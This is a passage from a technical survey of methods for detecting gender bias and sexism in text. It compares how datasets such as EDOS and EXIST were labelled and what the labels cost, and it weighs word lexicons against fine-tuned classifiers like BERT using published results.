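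Targeted collection doesn't always produce a balanced dataset. Chiril and colleagues used tweets collected with words such as "woman", "pregnant" and "cooking", but only 792 of the 9,282 (8.53%) contained a gender stereotype. A classifier trained on such data can keep its error rate low by labelling almost every tweet as free of stereotypes. Developers can offset this by giving the rare examples more weight in training or by repeating them.

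Chiril and colleagues instead added about 4,150 tweets to the training data. A program found them in other collections by their similarity to the known stereotypes and automatically labelled them as stereotypes. This saves people from labelling them, but some labels may be wrong, since a harmless tweet about women and kitchens may resemble a stereotyped one. The researchers sensibly tested only on original tweets that people had labelled, so wrong automatic labels could make the classifier worse but couldn't inflate its test score.

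Examples of fine-grained labels are also scarce, even in a dataset like EDOS, where only 68 of the 20,000 comments are labelled as condescending explanations. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples would require about 294,000 comments from the same already enriched source. *Explaining Matters* (2025), which also trains classifiers on EDOS, has a method specifically for the five rarest classes.

### Choosing and checking the annotators

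Three people labelled each EDOS comment. They came from a group of 19 trained annotators who had each passed a screening test of 200 comments. All 19 were women, because Kirk and colleagues wanted to involve the people sexism harms most and to reduce implicit bias in the labels.

The researchers had first tried ordinary crowdworkers on 200 comments with known answers, 57 of them sexist. Seven workers labelled each comment, and their majority vote was right for 96% of the sexist comments but only 4% of the others. The crowd had called almost everything sexist, so its overall accuracy was about 30%. Adding more raters can't correct this kind of mistake, because most of them share it. The majority vote of the trained annotators was right 96% of the time.

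The comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowdworkers. The trained annotators had to pass a 200-comment screening test, apparently on these same comments, so their high score partly reflects selection. EXIST used crowdworkers for its tweets, with detailed guidelines, attention checks and limits on batch size.

Kirk and colleagues don't report kappa or alpha for EDOS, but they released the individual labels, so others can calculate both. Chiril and colleagues had two annotators label 1,000 tweets, with a kappa of 0.79, then had one annotator label each remaining tweet. This saves money, but those tweets have no second label that could reveal a mistake.

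Even careful labelling leaves some errors. Two of the EDOS researchers reread 100 test comments on which all ten of the best classifiers had disagreed with the gold label, and concluded that the label was wrong in 24 of them. Some of a classifier's measured errors are therefore annotators' mistakes. The rate of wrong labels in the whole dataset is probably much lower than 24%, because these comments were unusually difficult.

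### What labelling costs

The basic cost of a labelled dataset is

cost = number of texts × raters per text × price per label

The price per label is the hourly wage divided by the number of labels a person completes in an hour. EDOS needed three labels for each of 20,000 comments, or 60,000 in total, and its annotators earned £16 an hour. The EDOS paper doesn't report how fast they worked. At one comment a minute, the labels would have cost about 27p each and £16,000 in total. At two a minute, the total would have been £8,000. The slower speed is plausible, since each of the 19 annotators would have worked about 53 hours over two months.

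Experts, who earned £20 an hour, also settled the disagreements. If a fifth of the comments had each taken one expert a minute, this would have added about £1,300. Recruitment, training and writing the codebook cost extra, and the annotators had to spend weeks reading abuse.

The rarer biased texts are, the more each biased example costs to collect. With three raters at 27p each, labelling a text costs about 80p. Nearly a quarter of the comments in EDOS were sexist, so each sexist comment cost about £3.30. In a random sample, each biased example would cost £16 if 5% of the texts were biased, and £80 if 1% were.

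The formula also shows that, for a fixed number of labels, using more raters per text means labelling fewer texts. EXIST's tweet dataset has 10,034 tweets with six raters each, or 60,204 labels. EDOS has almost the same number of labels but about twice as many texts. The extra raters make sense mainly if their disagreements are worth recording.

### How the two kinds of classifier learn

Developers divide the labelled texts before training, since a classifier could otherwise score well by memorising them. EDOS has 14,000 comments for training, 2,000 for comparing settings during development and 4,000 for the final test. EXIST also splits its tweets by date, with training tweets from September 2021 to February 2022 and test tweets from August and September 2022, and includes only one tweet per author. A classifier therefore can't gain from recognising an author or news story from the training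 set.

A bag-of-words logistic regression represents a text by the words in it and ignores their order. Training starts with all weights at zero. After each text, the program changes the weights by this rule:

new weight = old weight + r × (y − p) × x

Here y is the label (1 for sexist, 0 for not), p is the probability the classifier predicted, x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and r sets the step size.

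Suppose r is 1 and the first text is "women belong in the kitchen", labelled sexist. All weights start at zero, so the predicted probability is 0.5. The error is also 0.5, which raises the weights of all five words and the constant to 0.5. The second text, "the women left the kitchen", is labelled not sexist. Three of its words now have weights of 0.5, and adding the constant gives a sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The error is −0.88, so the weights of "the", "women" and "kitchen" fall to −0.38 and that of "left" falls to −0.88, while those of "belong" and "in" stay at 0.5.

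After training on two texts, the classifier has a sensible weight for "belong" but not for "in". Thousands more texts would correct the weight for "in", because the word occurs in all kinds of sentences. A rare word may never occur often enough for its weight to be corrected.

A model like BERT is first trained to predict hidden words in a large amount of unlabelled text. It turns each word into a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers, using the surrounding words and their positions. A special marker at the start of the text has its own list, which by the last layer summarises the whole text. To classify the text, the program applies much the same formula as logistic regression to that list. During fine-tuning, the error on each labelled example is used to adjust the weights in this final step and in the layers below it.

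In *GenderQuant*, Ananya, Parthasarthi and Singh (2019) trained models to guess the gender of a person missing from a sentence. In one example, the missing person "intends to marry lovely Gauri". In another, Raja "intends to marry lovely" followed by the missing person. Once a placeholder replaces the remaining name, both sentences contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, must give the same answer for both. Their model that read the words in order guessed a man for the first and a woman for the second.

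BERT's earlier training also helps when labels are scarce. "Wife" and "girlfriend" appear in similar sentences in the text it was trained on, so a labelled example containing one can improve how BERT classifies texts containing the other. Logistic regression has to learn a separate weight for each word.

On the yes-or-no task in EDOS, a classifier based on word frequencies had a macro F1 of 0.49, only slightly better than the 0.43 from labelling every comment "not sexist". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 0.76, and the newer DeBERTa scored 0.82. Word order doesn't explain all of this gap, because the fine-tuned models also benefited from earlier training, and the word-frequency model used decision trees instead of logistic regression.

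Unlabelled text from the same websites can help too. Kirk and colleagues trained DeBERTa further to predict hidden words in two million Reddit and Gab comments before fine-tuning it. Its yes-or-no score didn't change, but its score rose from 0.48 to 0.59 on the four categories and from 0.15 to 0.32 on the 11 types. DistilBERT gained much less, and its score on the four categories fell slightly.

### Training on disagreement

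Kirk and colleagues wanted annotators to apply the codebook regardless of their own opinions. On that view, a disagreement comes from a mistake or a gap in the rules, and someone should settle it. Experts decided whether a comment was sexist when the three annotators weren't unanimous, and chose the finer label when no two annotators agreed on one.

Since 2023, EXIST has treated disagreement between raters as information, and its dataset includes all six raters' answers for each tweet. Its organisers argue that people's perception of sexism depends on their background, so a single correct label may not exist. The raters for each tweet were a man and a woman from each of three age groups.

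A majority vote loses part of this information. It gives a 4–2 split the same label as a unanimous vote, and EXIST leaves out 3–3 splits when it scores systems on majority labels. The alternative is a soft label, the share of raters who said yes, which is 0.67 when four of six raters say yes.

Training on soft labels changes only one thing in the rule above: y becomes 0.67 instead of 1. If the classifier predicts 0.9, a majority label would push the probability higher, but the soft label pushes it down, so the classifier learns to predict how divided people will be. Tahaei and Bergler (2024), in *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection*, list other options, including dropping or down-weighting texts with too much disagreement and training on majority and soft labels together.

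Most systems still use the majority vote. *Overview of EXIST 2024* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 174 of that year's 412 entries predicted soft labels. In 2025, 284 of 873 did. The latest edition, which covers memes and videos but not tweets, received 523 soft entries out of 1,306, according to EXIST 2026's *Why EXIST?*. This edition also supplies recordings of people's eye movements, heart rate and brain activity as they looked at the material, in the hope of capturing reactions that their labels miss.

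The 2025 results suggest that predicting how annotators split is a different skill from predicting their majority label. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of EXIST 2025* that the best system for majority labels on tweets had an F1 of 0.82 for the sexist class. GrootWatch, the best team at predicting soft labels, ranked 15th on majority labels, with an F1 of 0.78. Its soft predictions scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the annotators.

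Plaza and colleagues wrote in 2024 that learning from disagreement had been shown to improve accuracy and reduce bias. A ranking of competing systems is weak evidence for this, because the systems differ in many other ways. A fair test would train the same model on the same texts, once with soft labels and once with majority labels.

Tahaei and Bergler come closer to such a test, but they changed the input and kept the majority label as the target. They gave the model six copies of each tweet, each paired with one rater's age, gender, education and ethnicity. F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.83 on the development set. Another version reached 0.84, but its input included the raters' own labels, which nobody would have for a new text.

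Even the gain to 0.83 is hard to interpret. Age and gender alone raised F1 to 0.81, but every tweet had raters from the same six combinations of age and gender, so those details can't help a model predict which tweets a majority will call sexist. The improvement may have come from the six copies, or from extra text cleaning that the simpler model didn't get. Applying the model to a new tweet is also a problem, because the tweet has no raters and someone would have to decide whose perspective to enter.

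The number of raters limits how precise soft labels can be. For the TikTok videos in the 2025 edition, Plaza and colleagues used pairs of students, one man and one woman, as raters, so the only possible soft labels are 0, 0.5 and 1.

Whether to settle disagreements between raters or keep them seems to depend on why the raters disagree. If one rater missed a joke, the disagreement is an error, and a soft label preserves that error. If the raters understood the comment the same way but disagree about what counts as biased, an expert's decision replaces one opinion with another. Most datasets probably contain both kinds of disagreement, and the labels alone don't distinguish them.

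### Why scores fall as the labels get finer

The best EDOS classifiers were much better at detecting sexism than at identifying its type.

| | Sexist or not | Four categories | 11 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples in the smallest class | 3,398 | 310 | 47 |
| Trained annotators' majority correct, in the 200-comment trial | 96% | 84% | 72% |
| Macro F1, always choosing the commonest class | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
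| Macro F1, median system | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Macro F1, best system | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

One reason is that the classifiers had only 47 training examples of condescending explanations, compared with 717 of the most common type, negative descriptions of women. Macro F1 weights each type equally, so failing on the rare type lowers the score as much as failing on the common one. The test set contains only 14 condescending explanations, so getting a few more right or wrong also changes the score noticeably.

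The types also overlap. Classifiers often confused negative descriptions of women with claims about natural differences between the sexes, because both involve stereotypes and differ only in tone. They also confused insults aimed at a woman with casual uses of the same words. The annotators' accuracy fell from 96% to 72%, which suggests that more examples wouldn't remove all the confusion. Kirk and colleagues say they can't tell how much of it comes from the overlap and how much from the uneven class sizes.

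The scores for the finer levels also slightly overstate how well a classifier would work in practice, because those tests contained only comments that people had already identified as sexist. A working system would have to find those comments first, and it would not assign finer labels to any it missed.

### Graded labels instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no label gives a mild stereotype the same value as a vicious one. Researchers can ask for a rating instead, but people use rating scales differently. Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, avoided this problem by having annotators compare sentences. They saw four at a time and picked the most and the least stereotypical. Those two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. An algorithm combined the results from 8,799 sets of four into a score from −1 to 1 for each of 2,976 sentences about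 gender, race, religion or profession.

The scores from two annotators had a correlation of 0.90. When Liu repeatedly split the judgements in half and calculated scores from each half, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.73. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, predicted scores for new sentences that had a correlation of 0.81 with the annotated scores.

Liu's method needs about three sets of four per sentence from each annotator, so it takes more reading than a yes-or-no label. The scores are relative to the other sentences in the collection. A score of 0.4 means a sentence was more stereotypical than most. Someone still has to choose a cut-off before a tool can flag anything. Graded labels therefore suit comparisons between groups of texts better than decisions about individual texts.

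A soft label gives the share of raters who consider a text sexist, so it cannot replace a grade of severity. If all six raters recognise a mildly sexist joke as sexist, its soft label is 1, the same as for a violent threat.

### Labels that need no annotators

Ananya and colleagues labelled their data automatically. Their program found the people mentioned in novels, news articles, film reviews and film summaries, and worked out each person's gender from a pronoun or first name. It then hid the mention, neutralised other pronouns and titles, and trained a classifier to predict the gender from the rest of the sentence. A sentence counted as strongly gendered if the prediction was confident and correct. The method produced more than 25 million labelled mentions from novels alone, which would have been impractical by hand.

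The bag-of-words model had the best AUC, 0.71 on novels, where the main model that used word order, an LSTM network, reached 0.67. The bag-of-words model was also slightly ahead on news (0.70 to 0.68), but behind on reviews (0.63 to 0.67) and summaries (0.62 to 0.66). It did best on the two collections with more than 20 million mentions each and worst on the two with fewer than 600,000. In the larger collections, a simple model has enough examples to learn a useful weight even for a rare word, which may make up for ignoring word order.

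But some of those useful words were names. The nouns that best predicted a woman included "Melvina" and "Lucile" in novels and the tennis player "Hingis" in news, while the boxer "Holyfield" predicted a man. The program that removed names had evidently missed some, and recognising a leftover name is not evidence of bias.

People found the task difficult too. Crowdworkers guessed the missing gender in 500 sentences from each collection, and when "neutral" was an option, they chose it 42% of the time. Their answers correlated modestly with the LSTM's, between 0.23 and 0.36.

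An AUC of 0.71 measures how well the model guesses gender, since nobody labelled the sentences as biased or unbiased. Ananya and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate facts from stereotypes. In the news, "was pregnant" strongly suggests a woman and "defense secretary" a man, but a reporter who uses either phrase may just be stating a fact. The method can, with little effort, find sentences in which men and women appear in different roles, but a person still has to judge whether the wording is unfair.

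## Testing both on the same texts, and what lexicons get wrong

A fair comparison between a lexicon and a classifier must test both on the same texts, with the same gold labels. Cryan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypes*, built one of each and ran them on the same articles about men and women. The classifier did clearly better, but how much of its lead came from sensitivity to context is less clear, because the two detectors also learned from different data.

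### A lexicon of 10,602 words

Cryan and colleagues started from English Wikipedia, about 2.1 billion words, instead of a personality scale. A program parsed the sentences and collected verbs whose subject was a word for a person, such as "he" or "woman", and adjectives that described such a word. For example, it took "ran" from "He ran away from her" and reduced it to "run". Removing words that weren't in the Oxford dictionary left 6,178 verbs and 4,424 adjectives.

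American crowdworkers then rated the 1,000 commonest verbs and the 1,000 commonest adjectives. On a scale from 1 to 7, they indicated how far they associated each word with a typical man, or with a typical woman, in US society. Nearly every word received more than 50 ratings of each kind. Its score is the t-statistic for the difference between them:

t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here M₁ is the average rating for a typical man and M₂ the average for a typical woman, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ratings. Suppose "gentle" averages 3.5 for men and 5.5 for women, with 50 ratings and a standard deviation of 1.4 for each. Then t is −2 / 0.28, or −7.1, which makes the word strongly feminine. In the actual ratings, most words scored close to zero.

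The ratings were fairly stable. When the researchers split the raters at random into two halves and calculated word scores from each half, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for adjectives and 0.82 for verbs. Scores from men and from women agreed almost as well, at 0.82 and 0.80.

That left about 8,600 words without ratings. Cryan and colleagues first tried methods that need no human labels. The best of these measured whether a word's embedding was closer to words like "he" or to words like "she", but its results correlated with the raters' scores at only 0.47 for adjectives and 0.41 for verbs. Counting how often Wikipedia applied a word to men rather than women did worse, at 0.09 and 0.29. How writers use a word for men and women apparently predicts poorly which gender readers associate with it.

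A linear regression worked better. It learned from the rated words how much weight to give each number in a word's embedding, then used those weights to predict scores for other words. On rated words held back from training, its predictions correlated with the raters' scores at 0.63 for adjectives and 0.57 for verbs. Most of this lexicon's scores therefore come from a trained model too. That model differs from the classifier mainly in that people labelled words, rather than articles, to train it.

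To score an article, a program adds up the scores of all its verbs and adjectives. A total above zero counts as masculine and a total below zero as feminine.

### The articles and the classifier

For the classifier, 980 crowdworkers and 110 students searched the web for articles. Each had to find four articles, one about a man who fitted common gender stereotypes, one about a man who contradicted them, and the same for women. Each article's label is the request it answered. The researchers dropped 27 texts that didn't seem to describe people, which left 4,333, including 385 from Wikipedia and 178 from *The New York Times*.

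Cryan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT twice, once on the articles about men and once on those about women. They used 80% of the articles for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% (about 433 articles) for testing. Another 203 crowdworkers rated the test articles, giving each at least four ratings. The researchers call these ratings reasonably consistent with the labels but give no figure for the agreement.

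The labels record whether a person fits a stereotype, not whether the text is biased. A neutral profile of a male chief executive is "consistent" with masculine stereotypes, and an equally neutral profile of a female boxer "contradicts" feminine ones. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that either detector can find unfair wording.

| | Accuracy, men | AUC, men | Accuracy, women | AUC, women |
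|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon, rated words only | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Lexicon, all words | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Each participant had to supply one article of each kind, so guessing would be right about half the time. The full lexicon made 141 mistakes and the classifier about 93. Even if their mistakes overlapped as little as possible, the difference would be about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test articles.

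A better cut-off wouldn't fix the lexicon's results either, because its AUC was also lower. Dividing each total by the article's length might help a little, but Cryan and colleagues report only the totals.

Adding the 8,600 words with predicted scores raised the lexicon's accuracy by 9 points for men and 6 for women, even though those scores were rougher than the ones for the smaller original set of words.

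### What the labels cost

The human labour for the lexicon and the classifier cost almost the same, if the students' unpaid work is counted at the crowdworkers' rate. Each rating session for the lexicon took about 15 minutes and paid $3, so the 1,097 sessions cost $3,291. A session produced 200 ratings, at 1.5 cents each. For the classifier, 980 crowdworkers found articles and also earned $3 each, for a total of $2,940, or 75 cents an article. The students received course credit, but paying for their articles at the same rate would have added $330, bringing the total to $3,270. These figures exclude the platforms' fees and the $223 spent on checking the test articles.

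The article task took longer, though, at about 25 minutes. It took about 454 hours in total, compared with 274 for the word ratings. At the word raters' hourly rate, the article task would have cost about $5,450.

But the classifier's results stopped improving at about 40% of the training data, and 10%, which Cryan and colleagues put at about 150 articles, was enough to beat the lexicon. The 150 articles seem to be for each of the two classifiers, because each had about 1,730 training articles. Two sets of 150 would have cost about $225, less than a tenth of what the word ratings cost. The researchers didn't try fewer ratings per word, so the lexicon may have been more expensive than necessary.

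Many projects can't get articles for 75 cents each. The participants could look for clear examples of each kind, so no one had to label hundreds of ordinary texts to find a few useful ones. A regulator checking the advertisements on a particular website can't collect its examples this way. The method also makes the test easier for both detectors, because people chose the articles for fitting or contradicting a stereotype, and most articles about people probably do neither very clearly.

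### Where the lexicon went wrong

Cryan and colleagues examined every test article that the lexicon had misclassified and gave a reason for each mistake. Five of the reasons concern how lexicons work.

| Reason for the mistake | Lexicon wrong | Classifier also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A telling word is missing from the lexicon | 8 | 0 |
| A phrase carries the meaning | 10 | 0 |
| The word describes something other than a person | 6 | 0 |
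| The person fits the stereotype in some ways and contradicts it in others | 27 | 4 |
| The text describes several people | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 61 | 7 |

The example of a missing word is "PhD", which appears in a sentence about inviting a woman to co-author a publication. Readers may associate a doctorate with men, but the lexicon contains only verbs and adjectives, so it leaves out this noun. Missing words are the easiest of the five problems to fix, at least when someone thinks to add them.

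Phrases are harder for lexicons to detect than single words. One article describes a man who "paints his fingernails, braids his hair and poses for gay magazines". The verb "paint" alone is little help, because it could just as well describe a house painter. A lexicon can include phrases, but an entry for "paints his fingernails" will not match "wears nail polish" or the many other variations.

Another article reports that the scientist Katie Bouman worked on seeing around corners "by analyzing tiny shadows". The lexicon lists "tiny" as feminine. With made-up scores of −6 for "tiny" and 2 for "analyze", the total is −4, so the text counts as feminine even though "tiny" describes the shadows, not Bouman. Cryan and colleagues had addressed this problem when they chose words for the lexicon, collecting only verbs and adjectives that Wikipedia applied to people. But when they scored the articles,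 they counted every listed verb and adjective, whatever it described.

A program could apply the same restriction when it scores a text. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) uses a lexicon of nearly 2,000 verbs that marks whether each verb gives its subject high agency, like "searched", or low agency, like "waited". The paper counts a verb only if its subject includes a name for the group under study, so the actions of a shadow or a bystander don't count. But the method covers only verbs, and it misses subjects like "she", which don't name a group, unless a program first works out whom the pronoun refers to.

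That step matters most when a text describes several people. In one of the misclassified articles, a man says he "volunteered to concentrate on family and home" because his wife "had more earning potential". Readers need to track which spouse did what to see that the article contradicts a stereotype about men, but a plain total mixes the two spouses. The classifier also failed on three of these ten articles, so BERT's use of context didn't fully solve the problem.

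Mixed descriptions caused the most mistakes. One woman writes that she lifts weights but is "a rather fragile excuse for a woman, constantly getting sick". The masculine and feminine words partly cancel out, so the total depends on which list has more or stronger matches. A reader can tell from the sentence's opening ("Even as I regularly work out") that the fragility is the main point. The classifier got 23 of these 27 articles right.

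Of the other 80 mistakes, Cryan and colleagues attributed 50 to subtle stereotypes or missing information. For example, a participant chose an article about the actor Peter Dinklage as contradicting masculine stereotypes because he is a dwarf, but the article didn't mention that he is. The remaining 30 came from participants who hadn't followed the instructions, and the classifier's output also differed from the label in 18 of these.

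If the lexicon classified all 61 articles in the table correctly, and its other results stayed the same, its accuracy would rise to about 82%, slightly above the classifier's average. That is optimistic, because fixing the lexicon would probably cause some new mistakes. Adding only the missing words would correct the classification of eight articles and raise accuracy by less than two points.

The table is also one-sided, because it starts from the lexicon's mistakes. The classifier made about 93 mistakes. Even if it failed on all 50 subtle cases, roughly 18 of its mistakes must have been on articles that the lexicon classified correctly. Cryan and colleagues don't analyse those, so they describe in detail how lexicons fail but say hardly anything about how classifiers do.

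### Stems, parts of speech and negation

Comparing the new scores with older lists revealed further problems. The new lexicon includes 38% of the entries in Bem's inventory and 48% of those in Gaucher and colleagues' list. Where the lists overlap, they agree on whether a word is masculine or feminine about 85% of the time. Among the exceptions, crowdworkers rated "loyal" as masculine and "confident" as feminine, the reverse of the older lists.

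Stems account for some of the conflicts. Cryan and colleagues found that "response" scored as feminine but "respond" as masculine, although both match the feminine stem "respon*". (The example is strange because "response" is a noun and their lexicon supposedly has none.) Listing whole words instead of stems avoids these conflicts but makes the list much longer.

Even a whole word can have two scores. "Yield" scored as masculine when it was a verb and feminine when it was an adjective, presumably in the form "yielding". A program can separate these two uses by labeling each word's part of speech before looking it up, but this doesn't help with a verb that has several meanings. "Run" is a verb in both "cars run on gas" and "politicians run for office", but it suggests ambition only in the second.

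Simple counts also ignore negation. In *BERTAgent*, Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues (2025) criticise existing tools for measuring agency for mishandling both negation and words with multiple meanings. They fine-tuned a language model to score how agentic a text is, and report that it outperformed the word-counting tools in their validation studies.

The scores in BERTAgent's *Tutorial* illustrate the difference. "We are motivated" scores 0.70, and "We are not motivated" scores −0.80. "This thing was made of lead" scores −0.04, close to neutral, while "We will lead our way out of trouble" scores 0.49. A "hard working individual" scores 0.44 and a "hardly working individual" scores −0.57, although a lexicon stem like "hard*" would match both.

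A developer could add a rule to a lexicon that reverses the score of any word after "not". That would fix the first pair but not the last, and every other way of denying a trait would need its own rule. In the tutorial, "Striving to achieve my goals" scores 0.73 and "struggling to achieve my goals" scores −0.67, though neither contains a negative word.

The developers picked these examples, so they are illustrations, not a test. The model's scores can also be inconsistent. "They are submissive" scores −0.68, but "They submitted to his will" scores only −0.08. According to *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), the model's training samples still came from existing dictionaries of agency, so gaps in those dictionaries may have affected what it learned.

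### Context or better training data?

The two detectors Cryan and colleagues compared differed in more than their ability to use context, so the study's design doesn't establish that context is why the classifier performed better.

One difference is that the lexicon had no nouns. The researchers extracted the words that best separated the "consistent" articles from the "contradictory" ones, and most were nouns. "Championship", "CEO", "gun" and "businessman" marked men who fitted the stereotype, while "child", "home", "daughter" and "makeup" marked women who did. The classifier could use all of these words, but the lexicon could use only those that also occurred as verbs or adjectives.

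The jump in accuracy from the 8,600 extra words suggests that coverage matters more than the researchers' own error analysis indicates. They attributed only eight mistakes to missing words, but they gave only one reason per article. An article with mixed verbs and adjectives might have been classified correctly if the nouns had also counted.

The training data also differed. The classifier learned from articles collected by the same participants, under the same instructions, as the test articles. It could learn, for example, that people asked for a stereotypical man often choose an athlete or a businessman. The lexicon's weights came from ratings of isolated words. Cryan and colleagues consider the comparison fair because both datasets reflect current language and rely on crowdworkers' judgements, but the classifier still had the advantage of training on the same kind of text it was tested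 on.

A bag-of-words classifier trained on the same labelled articles would have been a useful control. Any lead it had over the lexicon would come from the labels and the wider vocabulary. BERT's lead over the bag-of-words classifier would then be a better measure of what context and pretraining add together.

*Context-Aware Discrimination Detection in Job Vacancies using Computational Language Models* (Vethman, Adhikari and colleagues, 2022) included this control in a test on a related problem. The task was to find Dutch job advertisements that openly ask for a man or a woman, which is generally illegal. The usual method is to search for terms such as "male" or "lady" and have a person check the results. An advertisement may not ask for a male prison guard, but it may mention that the guard will work with male prisoners, and the search flags both.

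Five experts from the Dutch labour inspectorate and the national employment agency labelled 5,947 sentences that each contained a listed term. They strongly suspected discrimination in 28.8% of them, which was the list's precision. Precision by term ranged from 10.9% for "boy" to 60.7% for "female".

The researchers scored the classifiers by average precision, which combines precision at every possible cut-off:

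AP = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the precision and recall at cut-off i, so each precision counts in proportion to the recall gained at that cut-off. A method that can't rank the sentences at all scores about 28.8%, the share of discriminatory sentences. The best bag-of-words classifier scored 76.8% and BERT scored 83.3%.

A classifier with almost no access to word order thus achieved about 48 of the 54.5 points that BERT gained over the list. Its bag of words did include pairs of neighbouring words, and a pair like "male patients" contains the context that matters. Still, most of the improvement came from labelled examples, and the more sophisticated model added a modest amount. Something similar may well be true of the articles in Cryan and colleagues' test, although a stereotype in a whole article can depend on longer stretches of text than the meaning of "male" in a sentence does.

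BERT's advantage was larger on wording that the training data didn't cover. Vethman and colleagues removed all sentences with one term from the training data and tested the models on that term. For "lady" and "ladies", BERT's average precision was 0.67 and the best bag-of-words model's was 0.47. They also read the 100 sentences without any listed term that each model ranked as most suspicious. They judged 37 of BERT's probably discriminatory, compared with 7 of the best bag-of-words model's. Many contained job titles ending in "man", such as the Dutch for "craftsman", or asked only for the female form of an occupation. The researchers acknowledge that some readers consider the male titles neutral. But a list could not have flagged any of these sentences until someone added the titles to it.

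The simpler bag-of-words models did best with up to about 600 training sentences, and BERT overtook them at a little under 1,000. A bag-of-words classifier might therefore have matched BERT when trained on the 150 articles that were enough to beat Cryan and colleagues' lexicon. An article is longer than a sentence, though, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

Adding BERT would considerably reduce how much an inspector has to read. Of 1,000 sentences flagged by the list, about 288 are discriminatory. To find 80% of those by reading in random order, the inspector would have to read about 800 sentences. BERT reached 80% recall at 75% precision, so reading the roughly 307 sentences it flags would be enough. The list still contributes by selecting the sentences that BERT classifies.

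This test doesn't measure what the list missed among ordinary advertisements, because every labelled sentence contained a listed term. It also concerns open discrimination, which the experts could judge by asking whether "male" referred to the candidate. Stereotyped descriptions rarely have such a clear criterion, and even with it the experts' agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.56.

### Thirty job advertisements

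Cryan and colleagues also tested their masculine and feminine classifiers on job advertisements, which were not in the training data for either. They scored each advertisement as the masculine classifier's probability minus the feminine classifier's. An advertisement with a 90% chance of fitting masculine stereotypes and a 60% chance of fitting feminine ones would score 0.3, which indicates a masculine lean.

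They compared these scores with a 2017 survey in which people read 30 advertisements, estimated the percentage of women in each job and judged whether the wording would attract more men or women. They did the same for two commercial tools, Textio and Unitive, which they describe as lexicon-based. The intervals for BERT and Textio below are calculated from the published correlations with Fisher's method, which assumes the 30 advertisements are independent.

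| | Correlation with estimated share of women (95% interval) | Correlation with judged appeal to women (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.77 (0.57 to 0.88) | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.90) |
| Textio | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.78) | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.81) |
| Unitive | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The intervals for BERT and Textio overlap a good deal, but that doesn't mean the two are equally good. Both scored the same advertisements, so a proper test would account for how closely their scores agree. Cryan and colleagues don't report that. BERT's lead is encouraging, but with only 30 advertisements, its size is very uncertain.

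It is also unclear whether the correlations reflect biased wording or the type of job. People estimating the share of women in a job will rely heavily on what the job is. The classifiers had learned from articles in which words about sport, business and technology were strong clues, so they might have recognised typically male occupations without responding to biased wording. A better test would use differently worded advertisements for the same job, as Gaucher and colleagues did in their experiments.

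Cryan and colleagues didn't run their own lexicon, which they used in the main test, on the advertisements. They also didn't run the commercial tools on the articles. They left out the lists of Bem and of Gaucher and colleagues there too, because the words on those lists seldom occurred in the articles. Neither comparison included the free checkers that many employers use, which rely on the 2011 list.

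### A lexicon that gave the same answer every time

Lexicons appear to do even worse in a more recent comparison. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) wanted to measure how often language models describe people in agentic or communal terms. They needed a program that could label single sentences, so they tested several on 373 sentences.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching words from agentic and communal lists | 46.65% |
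| Classifier for positive and negative tone | 52.28% |
| Agency classifier from an earlier study | 66.49% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 88.20% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 91.33% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91.69% |

The lexicon's accuracy of 46.65% is exactly what a program would get by answering "communal" every time, because the test set had 174 communal sentences and 199 agentic ones. This suggests the lexicon was not working, so the 45-point gap is not strong evidence.

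The other scores confirm that string matching labelled everything "communal". Doing so gives that class a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4665, so its F1 is 0.636, and the F1 for the agentic class is zero. The macro F1 is then 0.3181, and the average weighted by class size is 0.2968. Wan and Chang report the same figures for string matching as percentages, 31.81 and 29.68.

Most likely, the lists matched few or none of the words in these sentences, and the program chose "communal" whenever the two counts were equal. A programming error could have had the same effect. Either way, this set-up couldn't separate the sentences at all, which is a reason to worry about coverage but doesn't show how accurate a lexicon is when it does find matches. The program should also have had a "no match" output, so that readers could tell an empty result from a communal sentence.

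The sentences favoured the trained models. Wan and Chang took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite each one twice, once to sound achievement-oriented and once to sound social or service-oriented. Two people checked the results, and each label was the majority of their two judgements and the original instruction. Fine-tuned BERT may have learned how GPT-3.5 writes when given these two instructions, as well as the general difference between agentic and communal language. A bag-of-words classifier might also have done well on such regular material, but Wan and Chang didn't include one.

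The older agency classifier scored 25 points lower than the new BERT classifier, although both are the same size and can use context. The new one had the advantage of training on sentences from the same source as the test, so the gap gives some idea of how much the training data matters.

Real biographies also contain many sentences that are neither agentic nor communal, such as those saying where someone studied. The checkers could mark a rewritten sentence as neutral, but the final dataset has only the agentic and communal labels, so the classifier assigns one of these to every sentence. When Wan and Chang applied it to biographies written by people, it labelled 68.87% of the sentences about men and 63.81% of those about women as agentic. Some of that gap could come from how the classifier labels neutral sentences, if biographies of men and women contain different kinds of facts.

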